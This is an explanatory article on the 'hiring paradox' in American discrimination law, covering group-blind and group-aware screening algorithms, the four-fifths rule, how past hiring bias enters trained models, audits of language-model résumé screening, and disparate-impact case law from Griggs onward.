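# The hiring paradox: group-blind algorithms, group-aware algorithms and discrimination law

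## The dilemma and the law behind it

The hiring paradox is an apparent dilemma in American employment discrimination law for employers that screen applicants with an algorithm trained on their past hiring. If an employer keeps race and sex out of the algorithm, the algorithm may repeat any bias in that hiring, and the applicants it disadvantages may sue. If the employer takes race and sex into account to correct the bias, applicants who lose out because of the correction may sue instead. Salem, Desai and Gupta, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, named the problem in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022). The paper combines legal analysis with mathematics and argues that the paradox has a solution.

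Salem and colleagues open with an example that involves no algorithm. In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, Microsoft promised to double the number of Black managers, senior individual contributors and senior leaders in its American workforce by 2025. As a federal contractor, Microsoft was subject to anti-discrimination rules enforced by the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs. On 18 September 2020, the department announced that Microsoft would pay $3 million in back pay and interest to 1,229 applicants because of disparities in its hiring. Salem and colleagues mention only Asian applicants, but the office had also found disparities against Black and Hispanic applicants for software engineering jobs between 2012 and 2014. The case rested on statistics. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Hiring Bias Settlement Sidesteps DOL Pay Claims* (2020)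 quotes the agreement as citing "a statistically significant disparity" against minority applicants. Microsoft did not admit liability.

Before the end of the month, the same office wrote to Microsoft about the June promise. According to Microsoft's *Responding to the OFCCP on our June diversity commitments*, the office wrote that the plan "appears to imply that employment action may be taken on the basis of race", and asked the company to prove that it was doing nothing illegal. Microsoft replied that it hired and promoted the most qualified person and that its programmes widened the pool of candidates. The bank Wells Fargo, which had made a similar pledge, received a similar letter, in which the office's director, Craig Leen, wrote that contractors had to set goals for employing minorities and women but "must not engage in discriminatory practices in meeting these goals". Fox Business'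 *Microsoft, Wells Fargo satisfied Trump Labor Department on hiring more Black employees* reports that the office said it was satisfied and closed the Wells Fargo inquiry in October and the Microsoft one in December.

The office's two positions conflict less than Salem and colleagues suggest. The settlement concerned past hiring for technical jobs, while the letter concerned a public target for senior posts, which the settlement did not require Microsoft to adopt. The legal grounds also differed. The office brought the hiring case under Executive Order 11246, which then barred federal contractors from discriminating. In the letter, it raised Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Still, within a few weeks the same office had taken money from Microsoft over racial disparities in hiring and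 questioned the company's plan to reduce a racial disparity in senior posts.

### How a screening algorithm works

Screening is the stage at which an employer decides which applicants to interview. To automate it, the employer or a software supplier first gathers records of past applicants. Each record supplies inputs, such as words in the résumé, test scores, college grades and years of experience. The developer then chooses an outcome for the algorithm to predict, such as whether the company hired the person or how a manager later rated their work. Training finds the combination of inputs that best predicts this outcome in the old records. The algorithm then uses that combination to score new applicants. The employer sets a cutoff and interviews the people above it.

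The choice of outcome matters a great deal because no record contains what the employer wants to know. Past hiring decisions reflect recruiters' opinions of candidates, while performance ratings reflect supervisors' opinions and exist only for people who were hired. Salem and colleagues point out that nobody observes a candidate's true ability, least of all a rejected candidate's, and that this makes it hard to measure either the bias in the data or how well a method removes it.

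A group-blind algorithm, also called "unaware" in the literature, does not receive applicants' race, sex or other protected characteristics. A group-aware algorithm uses such information at some stage of its design, training or use. That definition covers very different practices, from checking the finished tool's results separately for men and women to adding five points to every woman's score.

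### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic is called disparate treatment. A warehouse manager who throws away applications from women because they are women commits it, even if the manager doesn't dislike women and believes the work would harm them. Since good motives are no excuse, a well-meant correction for past bias can also be disparate treatment.

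Disparate impact requires no intention to discriminate. Suppose the warehouse hires only people taller than five feet eight inches. The rule applies to everyone, but it excludes nearly all women and only a minority of men. If the job does not require tall workers, the rule is unlawful even though nobody adopted it to keep women out. An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity, and an applicant can answer that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked just as well.

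Ajunwa (2020), in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, connects the two doctrines with two ideas of equality. Disparate treatment goes with anti-classification, the principle that employers should never take certain traits into account. Disparate impact goes with anti-subordination, the principle that employers should not reinforce the low status of a disadvantaged group, even by neutral rules. Someone who holds only to anti-classification will object to a group-aware correction and see little wrong with an unequal result from a neutral tool. Someone who believes in anti-subordination will tend to accept the correction and object to the unequal result. Title VII contains elements of both principles.

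### The four-fifths rule

Almost any round of hiring produces some difference between groups, so enforcement agencies needed a way to decide which differences deserved attention. Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.80 is a sign of disparate impact. The impact ratio is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's. Suppose an algorithm screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and selects 30 from A and 18 from B. The impact ratio is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60, so the algorithm fails. It would have had to select at least 24 people from group B to pass.

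The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency for enforcing Title VII, adopted in 1978 with three other federal bodies. Under the text published by the EEOC (2024), a ratio below four-fifths will "generally" count as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for a disparate impact. A gap based on small numbers may not count. If each group has ten applicants and the employer selects three from one and two from the other, the ratio is 0.67, but the difference is only one person. A smaller gap may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". If each group has 10,000 applicants and the employer selects 3,000 from one and 2,600 from the other, the ratio is 0.87, but chance would almost never produce a difference that large. The 30 and 18 in the first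 example are about two standard errors apart, roughly the conventional threshold for ruling out chance.

An employer that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact generally counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by producing evidence that it predicts or represents job performance. Salem and colleagues add that no precise figure defines disparate impact and that courts have also used other statistical tests. In practice, software companies nonetheless aim to satisfy the four-fifths rule. In a survey cited by Salem and colleagues, compliance with the rule was the only specific claim that vendors of pre-employment assessments made publicly. Salem and colleagues object that a tool built to hit the ratio takes no account of how good the candidates are and may set up the people it selects to fail.

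According to JD Supra, earlier EEOC guidance applied the Guidelines to algorithmic hiring tools and called the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb". The commission may soon rescind the Guidelines' interpretive portions. The National Law Review reports that the commission's 2026 agenda projected a final rule in November, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. No final rule had appeared by early December 2026. Rescission would remove the federal government's best-known measure of disparate impact, but the ban would remain, because it is in the statute and only Congress or the courts can change it.

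### The argument in five premises

The dilemma can be set out as follows.

1. Records of past hiring carry bias against some groups.
2. A group-blind algorithm trained on those records reproduces the bias.
3. The resulting disparity in selection rates exposes the employer to liability for disparate impact.
4. The employer cannot remove the disparity without using information about group membership.
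5. Using that information is disparate treatment.

Therefore every choice open to the employer exposes it to liability.

Salem and colleagues describe the dilemma less formally and more cautiously. They write that disparate impact claims "may fit quite well" with the results of unaware algorithms, which are neutral on their face but can still produce unequal outcomes. A more aware algorithm, they write, "may run into a disparate treatment challenge". Both statements are weaker than premises 3 and 5 would have to be to prove that the employer has no lawful option.

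Premises 1, 2 and 4 are claims about data and algorithms. Premise 4 is the most ambitious of these because a single workable method that did not use group membership would disprove it. Salem and colleagues, who named the paradox, cite computer science research to support this premise. Deleting protected characteristics from applications may leave the bias in place, and deleting everything that correlates with them may discard information that predicts performance well. But Salem and colleagues also propose replacing exact scores with ranges, and they describe a possible exception to premise 4, a version that groups applicants by similarities in their data and needs no demographic labels.

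Premises 3 and 5 are claims about law. Premise 3 is only that the employer is legally exposed, and an employer with a well-validated tool might still win. Premise 5 is much too broad if "using" covers every use. The Guidelines call for employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect people by race, sex and ethnic group, and an employer can hardly calculate an impact ratio without these records. The agencies have therefore long regarded counting by group as good practice, and the dispute is over what the employer may do with the count. Premise 5 also depends on how disparate treatment is defined. Salem and colleagues describe it as a ban on the "intentional use" of race or other protected classes in an employment decision, which makes almost any group-aware selection suspect. But the statute forbids discriminating *against* an individual because of race or sex, which leaves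 room to ask whether anyone was worse off.

The list also depends on an unstated assumption that the employer must either leave the algorithm alone or correct it by group. The employer could instead predict a different outcome, recruit from different places, or stop using the algorithm, although Microsoft's experience suggests that stopping would not end the difficulty.

Ajunwa uses the word "paradox" for a different problem. Employers often automate hiring because they expect it to remove human bias, but she argues that in some cases automation has copied and amplified that bias. Her example is a recruiting system at Amazon. Engineers in Edinburgh built 500 computer models that searched past candidates' résumés for some 50,000 key terms, and within a year they noticed that the system preferred men. It downgraded résumés containing the word "women's" and filtered out people who had attended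 either of two women-only colleges, possibly because most of the résumés in the training data came from men.

This is a conflict between automation's purpose and its effect, and it corresponds to premises 1 and 2. It does not prevent the employer from fixing the tool. Ajunwa wants the law to press employers to do so by treating a failure to audit and correct an automated hiring system for disparate impact as prima facie evidence of discriminatory intent, meaning evidence that suffices unless the employer rebuts it. The hiring paradox arises only when the employer starts to correct the tool and its lawyers ask whether the correction is itself discrimination.

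### How much the dilemma claims

"Exposed to liability" can mean at least three things, and the case for the paradox differs greatly depending on which one its defenders mean.

The paradox can mean that an employer with biased records breaks the law whichever choice it makes. That would be true only if premise 3 established liability with no available defence, and premise 5 held for every use of group information that could remove the disparity. Salem and colleagues report that legal scholars often consider the paradox insoluble after *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a city that discarded a promotion test because of the racial pattern in its results, but they reject that view. *Ricci* also fits that view poorly, because the Court adopted a standard that it said "gives effect to both provisions".

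A more modest claim is that both choices carry a risk of a lawsuit or an investigation. The Microsoft episode supports this weaker claim, since the company paid to settle one matter without admitting fault and had to defend itself in another that came to nothing. But nearly all hiring carries some legal risk, and an employer who might be sued for a lawful act still has a lawful option, even if defending it is expensive. The important question is then how large each risk is. *Using Algorithms to Tame Discrimination* (Desai, Gupta and Salem, 2023), the law review version of the earlier paper, suggests that even the perception of risk could lead companies to do nothing about diversity.

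The remaining possibility is that one of the choices is legal and the employer cannot tell which. This seems the most plausible of the three. An employer has to choose a tool before any court has ruled on it, and the official advice can change while the tool is in use. Desai and colleagues warned that a later administration might return to the first Trump administration's suspicion of diversity plans, and the events of 2026 have gone further. The EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action after finding that they contradicted the text of Title VII. Desai and colleagues had relied on those guidelines for the legality of some voluntary plans. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, released an opinion on disparate impact. According to Morenoff (2026), the opinion concludes that the established reading of Title VII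 on this point exceeds federal power under the Constitution, and proposes a minimum set of changes to make it constitutional. The federal personnel office then removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis expects this change to have limited practical effect on private employers.

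Both shifts favour the group-blind algorithm, at least where the federal government is the likely opponent. But private applicants can still sue under either theory, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts that hear their cases.

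## How a group-blind algorithm carries past bias forward

The first two premises of the paradox are that records of past hiring are biased and that a group-blind algorithm trained on them reproduces the bias. The best evidence for the first premise comes from experiments in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in a signal such as the applicant's name. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago this way and found that applications with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts the penalty for a Black name in that experiment at 2.1 percentage points, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026)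 puts it at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

Those figures are averages over many employers, so a gap in one company's records may have another cause. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out that unequal schools and family circumstances produce real differences between applicants, and that not all firms discriminate. Premise 1 is therefore probably true of employers in general, but it has to be checked for any particular one. Premise 2 is harder to assess because it depends on how the bias entered the records and on what the algorithm predicts.

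### Where the bias enters

Label bias is error in the outcome that the algorithm learns to predict. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) gives the example of a résumé-scoring system trained on a biased hiring manager's scores. It models the bias as a one-sided error, in which some members of one group who deserved a positive label receive a negative one. Suppose that 30 people in each of two groups of 100 deserved to be hired. If recruiters wrongly rejected 40% of the deserving people in the second group, the records would show 30 hires from the first group and 18 from the second. An algorithm trained on these records would still learn from the wrong labels even if the column for race or sex were deleted.

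A group-blind algorithm cannot attach the wrong labels to a group directly, but it can do so through proxies. American neighbourhoods and high schools are so segregated that either can serve as a proxy for an applicant's race. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a finished model that leaves out race may still contain proxies for it. The employer's choice of inputs can add to the problem. If the employer records which high school applicants attended but not how well they did there, the algorithm will mark down a strong student from a weak school. Salem and colleagues give the example of SAT scores, which some consultancies and banks have used even for candidates with advanced degrees. In 2015 the average reading score was 433 for students with family incomes below $20,000 and 570 for those above $200,000.

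Having little data on a group causes a different kind of error. An algorithm can learn about job performance only from people who got the job. If a company has hired few women, its records contain little evidence about which women do well, so the predictions will be more accurate for men even if the company removes the sex column.

Blindness makes the remaining mechanism worse. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a company that predicts future sales partly from managers' ratings. The managers rate men sensibly but give every woman the lowest mark, so the ratings help predict sales only for men. An algorithm without data on gender has to treat a low rating as a sign of lower sales for everyone, so it underestimates the women. With that data, it could learn to disregard the ratings for women.

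The same paper measures how large this effect can be, using data on American students who entered eighth grade in 1988. The sample had 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college, and the algorithms predicted which of them would earn low college grades. In simulated admissions, with the share of admitted students whose grade average was below 2.75 held at 14%, the race-blind algorithm admitted a class that was 7% Black and the race-aware algorithm one that was 19% Black. Because high school results predicted college grades differently for the two groups, the race-blind algorithm had placed some Black students in the riskiest fifth when they belonged in the safest tenth. These were students rather than job applicants, and the sample of Black students was small, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

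### The club example

An example shows how label bias and a proxy combine. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants of equal ability. In the past, recruiters hired 30% of A and 18% of B, an impact ratio of 0.60. A social club has 80 members in group A and 20 in group B, and membership is unrelated to ability. Within each group, the recruiters ignored club membership.

| | From A | From B | Past hires | Past hire rate |
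|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 members | 80 | 20 | 24 + 3.6 = 27.6 | 27.6% |
| 100 non-members | 20 | 80 | 6 + 14.4 = 20.4 | 20.4% |

An algorithm trained only on club membership and past decisions will correctly find that members were hired more often, so it will rank every member above every non-member. If the employer again has 48 places, all of them go to members, four-fifths of whom belong to group A. On average, 38.4 people from A and 9.6 from B are selected. The impact ratio falls from 0.60 to 0.25, although the algorithm had no data on anyone's group and the recruiters never considered club membership.

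The algorithm ends up more biased than the recruiters it learned from because of its ranking, not its predictions. If the employer instead held a lottery that gave each club member a 27.6% chance and each non-member a 20.4% chance, group A's selection rate would be 26.2% and group B's 21.8%, a ratio of 0.83. The lottery would be less biased than the recruiters because club membership is only an imperfect guide to group membership. Ranking applicants and applying a cutoff turns the seven-point difference between members and non-members into a rule that admits only members.

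Without the club or any other proxy, all 200 applicants would look alike and receive the same score of 24%. The labels would be just as biased, but the algorithm could not score group B lower than group A. Blindness does protect group B from the most harmful case, an algorithm that predicts past decisions and knows each applicant's group. That algorithm would rank all of A above all of B and give A every place.

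A real screening tool has many inputs, most of which should relate to ability, so a single club would matter less than it does in this example. But a real résumé also contains many weak proxies for group membership, which training can combine.

### When the bias reverses

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that an algorithm trained on biased recruiters' hires can favour the group they discriminated against. In the paper's model, a recruiter sees an applicant's recorded qualifications, *X*, and unrecorded information, *U*, such as the impression the applicant made in an interview. The recruiter uses both to estimate the applicant's future performance, *Y*. The recruiter hires members of the favoured group if the estimate is at least *c*, but members of the other group only if it is at least *c* + *τ*, where *τ* measures the bias. The algorithm is trained to predict performance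 from the records of the people hired.

Members of the disfavoured group who were hired despite the higher bar had to be better in ways that the records do not show. The larger *τ* is, the better they perform compared with others with the same recorded qualifications, and the more highly the algorithm rates new applicants from their group.

The club example reverses in the same way. Suppose true performance in both groups is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the recruiters can see it. To hire 30% of A, they take everyone above 70, and these hires average 85. To hire 18% of B, they take everyone above 82, and these hires average 91. Most of the hired non-members come from B, so hired non-members average 89.2 and hired members 85.8. A blind algorithm that predicts performance therefore ranks non-members first. The impact ratio is again 0.25, but this time group A has the lower selection rate.

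Rambachan and Roth found the reversal in a simulation using records of police searches in New York. As they made the simulated searches more biased against African Americans, an algorithm that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half. When the algorithm instead predicted whether police would search someone, more bias put more African Americans in that half. They also show that the algorithm inherits the bias in the usual direction if the developer assumes that everyone who was never hired would have performed poorly.

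Their result depends on conditions that many employers will not meet. It assumes that performance is measured without bias, yet a company whose recruiters hold women to a higher standard may well have supervisors who underrate them. It also assumes that recruiters chose the best candidates from the group they disliked, but Kleinberg and colleagues describe a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only those who interviewed badly. An algorithm trained on that manager's hires would underestimate women. Rambachan and Roth also cite several papers reporting that developers of hiring algorithms commonly train them to predict past human decisions.

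Premise 2 is thus true of a blind algorithm that predicts biased decisions or ratings from inputs that reveal group membership, as many hiring tools do. Blindness reduces the bias if the inputs reveal little about the group. A blind algorithm can even reverse the bias if it predicts a fair measure of performance among people whom a biased recruiter let through. Rambachan and Roth also show that when the inputs identify the group only imperfectly, more bias in the data can move the gap between the groups in either direction.

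### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known hiring algorithm to go wrong is Amazon's recruiting system, which Ajunwa used as her example. The details come from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources. Amazon's team began work in 2014 and trained its models on résumés submitted over a ten-year period. The system rated candidates from one to five stars. It gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants shared, such as writing particular kinds of code, and favoured verbs more common on men's résumés, including "executed" and "captured".

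Engineers edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms they had caught, including "women's". But the models might still have used other proxies to sort candidates, and an ordinary verb is much harder to spot as a proxy than the name of a women's college. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Dastin's sources, the tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

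The Amazon episode is good evidence that proxies for sex remain in the data after sex itself is deleted. It is weaker evidence of label bias, because most of the résumés came from men. That imbalance alone could have led the system to favor words men tend to use, even if Amazon's recruiters had judged every applicant fairly.

### Audits of language models

Many employers now screen résumés with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Premise 2 describes these models less well. A language model learns from a very large amount of text, and its developer then trains it further to behave as people want. Unless the employer adapts it, the model has not been trained on the employer's past decisions, so any bias comes from the text or the developer's training. Most audits also give the model an applicant's name, so they test how it responds to a signal of race or sex rather than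 how it screens blind.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing group-blindness. The researchers wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 variants of each, changing only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest one of four ethnic groups and one of two sexes. When asked, language models identified both traits almost perfectly. Languages revealed ethnicity, while sex became clearer as details were added. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one model's score for identifying sex rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Across 18 models, résumés suggesting Chinese and Caucasian men tended to rank highest, and those suggesting Indian and Malay candidates lowest. The gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked groups averaged six or seven percentage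 points, both in how often a résumé beat a neutral version and in how often it received the top score for a job.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, repeated the exercise with 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all of which listed English as the only language. Nine models still identified the applicant's background about 76% of the time, from sentences about community work and interests. This made almost no difference to their scores, with any common effect of ethnicity below 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models shortlisted everybody, so the shortlisting test could not have detected much of an effect. Both studies found that removing names does not hide who applicants are, but their results differ on whether this changes the model's decisions. Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotyped clues, so their study is a test of what can happen rather than an estimate of what usually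 does. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) also reports that removing names does not hide an applicant's sex, in German résumés written by language models.

Audits that leave the names in often find a preference for women and minority candidates. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles, matched to real American job postings and identical except for a distinctively Black or white name, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone interview for each candidate. GPT-3.5, from 2023, approved candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

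Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in the same direction. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether models could pick the better of two candidates when one had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 96% of the time, and many models did worse. When the candidates were equally qualified, the models often chose one anyway, and in occupations such as software engineering some favoured Black candidates and women.

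Keita and colleagues found the opposite when they turned 2,484 résumés into male and female versions and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With the wording held constant, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the models played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played a senior expert.

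The most up-to-date audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, candidates with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to be sure of. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic signal did. However, the study used only 12 basic profiles in each field and indicated demographic group only through names.

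### Why the directions differ

A model's bias depends partly on its age. Gao and colleagues suggest that early models repeated the patterns in their training text, that developers then overcorrected, and that later training has brought the models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account: they favored white names in 2023, slightly favored Black names in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. But the evidence for the early stage comes from a single model, and an audit of outputs cannot show which part of the training changed them.

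Bias can also depend on the task. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which some groups did better when models chose whom to hire and worse when the same models assigned salaries. A plausible reason is that estimating a salary means predicting what someone would earn in a market where men earn more, while choosing whom to hire means judging what the employer ought to do, and developers have trained their models to be careful about such judgments. The job advertisement can also affect the result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, contrasts the common finding that models prefer women with work by Sivakaminathan and Musi, who found that ChatGPT's evaluations reproduced the gendered language of advertisements in male-dominated fields.

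Some of the disagreement comes from how the audits were designed. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two equivalent résumés, the models mostly chose the first one, and the results showed an apparent impact ratio of 0.39 against minority candidates. Once the researchers allowed ties, most models declared a tie at least 94% of the time and the disparity disappeared. This does not explain the findings of Tan and colleagues, who allowed ties and showed each pair in both orders.

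Most of these gaps are small, but whether they matter legally depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of two percentage points gives an impact ratio of 0.96 if half of the favoured group pass, and 0.80 if only a tenth do. An employer therefore can't infer from published audits which group its own tool will disadvantage, or by how much. It has to test the version it uses, with its own instructions and job advertisements.

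### The comparison with human recruiters

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a hiring algorithm should be compared with the human recruiters an employer would go back to without it. They imagine a company whose algorithm, trained on its managers' past choices, selects mostly men. The algorithm has exposed a bias that the managers already had. If the company goes back to relying on the managers, the bias will remain but no longer be visible. A better response would be to have the algorithm predict something that depends less on the managers' opinions, such as a more objective measure of productivity.

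Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove. Recruiters may lie about their reasons or not know them, and one eye-tracking study found that they spend about six seconds on a résumé. With an algorithm, an investigator can see which outcome the developer chose, which inputs it supplied and which records it used. The investigator can also change one feature of an application and run it again. This depends on someone keeping the records, and they warn that without a requirement to keep them, detection could become harder than it is now.

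The argument is persuasive for an algorithm that an employer trains on its own data, but less so for a language model, whose training data the employer cannot inspect. Swapping names still works as a test, but the audits show how much the answer can depend on the format of the question. An algorithm is also not always an improvement on the recruiters it replaces, as the club example shows. The audit by Gao and colleagues copied the design of the Kline experiment, so the models can be roughly compared with human employers. GPT-3.5 preferred white names about as much as the employers did, and most later models had a smaller gap or one in the other direction. The comparison is rough because the employers were answering what they took to be real applications, while the models were judging invented profiles.

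Even if the algorithm is fairer than the recruiters, the employer may face a claim over the disparity that remains. The evidence that Kleinberg and colleagues want preserved would help a rejected applicant prove that claim, but only if the applicant knows the employer used an algorithm. Critics of AI acknowledged to Dastin in 2018 that applicants might never find out.

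## When a neutral screening tool breaks the law

A rejected applicant who does learn about the algorithm must show that the disparity it produced is unlawful. Under premise 3 of the paradox, such a disparity exposes the employer to liability. The extent of that exposure depends on a legal test that the Supreme Court first developed for diplomas and paper exams.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Before 1965, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company started requiring new employees in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having the high school diploma it already required. The rules were the same for everyone, but the state had sent Black children to inferior segregated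 schools. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The diploma requirement alone would have had an impact ratio of 0.35, below the 0.8 threshold of the later four-fifths rule.

A federal appeals court upheld Duke Power's rules because it found no racial purpose behind them, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, by Scherer, King and Mrkonich, quotes the Court's holding that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer could keep such a practice only by showing that it related to job performance. Duke Power could not show this. White employees hired before the rules existed were still doing the work well without meeting them. Scherer and colleagues suspect from the timing that the company meant to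 exclude Black workers, but the Court did not base its decision on that.

The diploma was a proxy for race, as club membership or neighbourhood can be in a trained model. But Duke Power had never checked whether its requirements predicted good work, whereas a model's developer starts from a measured correlation. Much of the dispute over premise 3 is about how far that correlation justifies using the model.

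The Supreme Court set out a three-step test for disparate-impact cases in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). In 1989 it made these cases harder to win, and Congress responded in 1991 by writing a version of the test into Title VII. The plaintiff must show that "a particular employment practice" causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer proves this, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative practice that has less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

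### What counts as the practice

At Duke Power, the challenged practice was easy to identify. With a screening tool, it could be one of the inputs, the way the model combines them, the score, the cutoff, or the whole system. The 1991 law helps the plaintiff by letting the court treat a decision process as one practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". Scherer and colleagues explain why many models fit that description. A neural network repeatedly combines its inputs over many layers, so even the developer may be unable to trace a score back to particular words on a résumé. This opacity makes the tools hard to question, but it makes this part of the plaintiff's case easier.

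A balanced final result also does not protect an employer from claims about its screening stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones. The Supreme Court held that the people who had failed the test could still challenge it. Similarly, if an employer's algorithm rejects too many women, those women could have a claim even if the employer hires enough of the remaining women to balance the totals.

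It is less clear how large the disparity must be. Scherer and colleagues point out that the Court in *Albemarle* required a "significantly different" racial pattern without saying whether this meant statistical significance. With enough applicants, almost any difference is statistically significant. If a tool selects 30% of a million applicants from one group and 29.8% of a million from another, the gap is about three standard errors, although the impact ratio is 0.99. Scherer and colleagues want courts to use a flexible test of reasonableness instead. That would spare large employers from claims over trivial gaps but make it harder to know in advance whether a tool is safe.

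### Whether predicting a biased rating is a defence

Employers commonly prove job-relatedness by validation, for example with a study showing that scores correlate with some measure of job success. Barocas and Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), worried that employers using trained models could establish this defence too easily. Developers build such models to find correlations, so nearly every working model will come with evidence that it predicts something. If that is enough, employers can justify a disparity by showing that the model is accurate, even where the correlation reflects earlier discrimination. *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, a policy brief from the American think tank Brookings, calls the result a "near tautology".

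In the club example, recruiters had hired members more often than non-members, although membership had nothing to do with ability. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, that gap would be about 12 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. A study would validate the tool if it measured success by past hiring decisions, but it would find no correlation if it measured true performance.

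Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, replies that a correlation with some recorded outcome should not satisfy the employer's burden. In her view, the employer must show that the model is substantively valid, meaning it accurately measures skills or attributes relevant to the particular job. An employer that cannot show this must repair the tool or stop using it. The club tool would fail this test no matter how strong the correlation was.

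Older law gives Kim's position some support. The paper mill in *Albemarle* defended its tests with a study comparing employees' scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because the rankings were so vague that nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. The case therefore does not settle what happens when supervisors use a precise rating scale unfairly. The Uniform Guidelines, which cover that situation more directly, warn of possible bias in subjective evaluations and call for employers to examine their measures of performance for anything that would unfairly alter one group's scores.

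Barocas and Selbst are right that the defence could be too generous to a model that predicts sales figures or well-designed performance reviews, since those outcomes can be biased in ways that are hard to prove. Their worry applies much less to a model that predicts whom the recruiters would have hired. Past hiring decisions don't measure performance, and an employer that claimed they did would be using its old practice to justify that same practice. The employer in the hiring paradox has this second kind of model. That employer is more exposed to liability than premise 3 requires, but mostly because it cannot justify its tool.

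A model can be poor even when the measure of performance is sound. Brookings gives the example of a model that is always right about a majority making up 95% of the population and always wrong about the other 5%, so its overall accuracy is 95%. A model can also be perfectly accurate for one group and no better than chance for another while selecting both at the same rate. Selection rates would then not reveal the problem, and the employer could hire people from the second group who were likely to fail. A model validated on applicants in a city may also not work in the countryside.

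Scherer and colleagues would have courts ask whether the model rests on the essential functions of the job, identified by a proper job analysis. This test would exclude a model that merely imitates recruiters, but it would not require the employer to explain every correlation. The Justice Department proposed a looser standard in its June 2026 opinion, under which any practice that is "rational, convenient, or helpful" to the business would be acceptable.

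### An alternative the employer refuses

To propose an alternative to a traditional test, a plaintiff had to find another test and show that it worked. With a trained model, the developer can remove an input, retrain and compare the results. Brookings gives the example of a résumé tool that awards extra points for playing lacrosse, which may correlate with teamwork but is also associated with affluent white men. Without that word, the model may use others, such as "team", that predict success for a wider range of people. According to Brookings, many vendors report that they can often reduce the disparity with little loss of accuracy. If so, an employer that never looked for a version with less disparity may have trouble defending the one it used.

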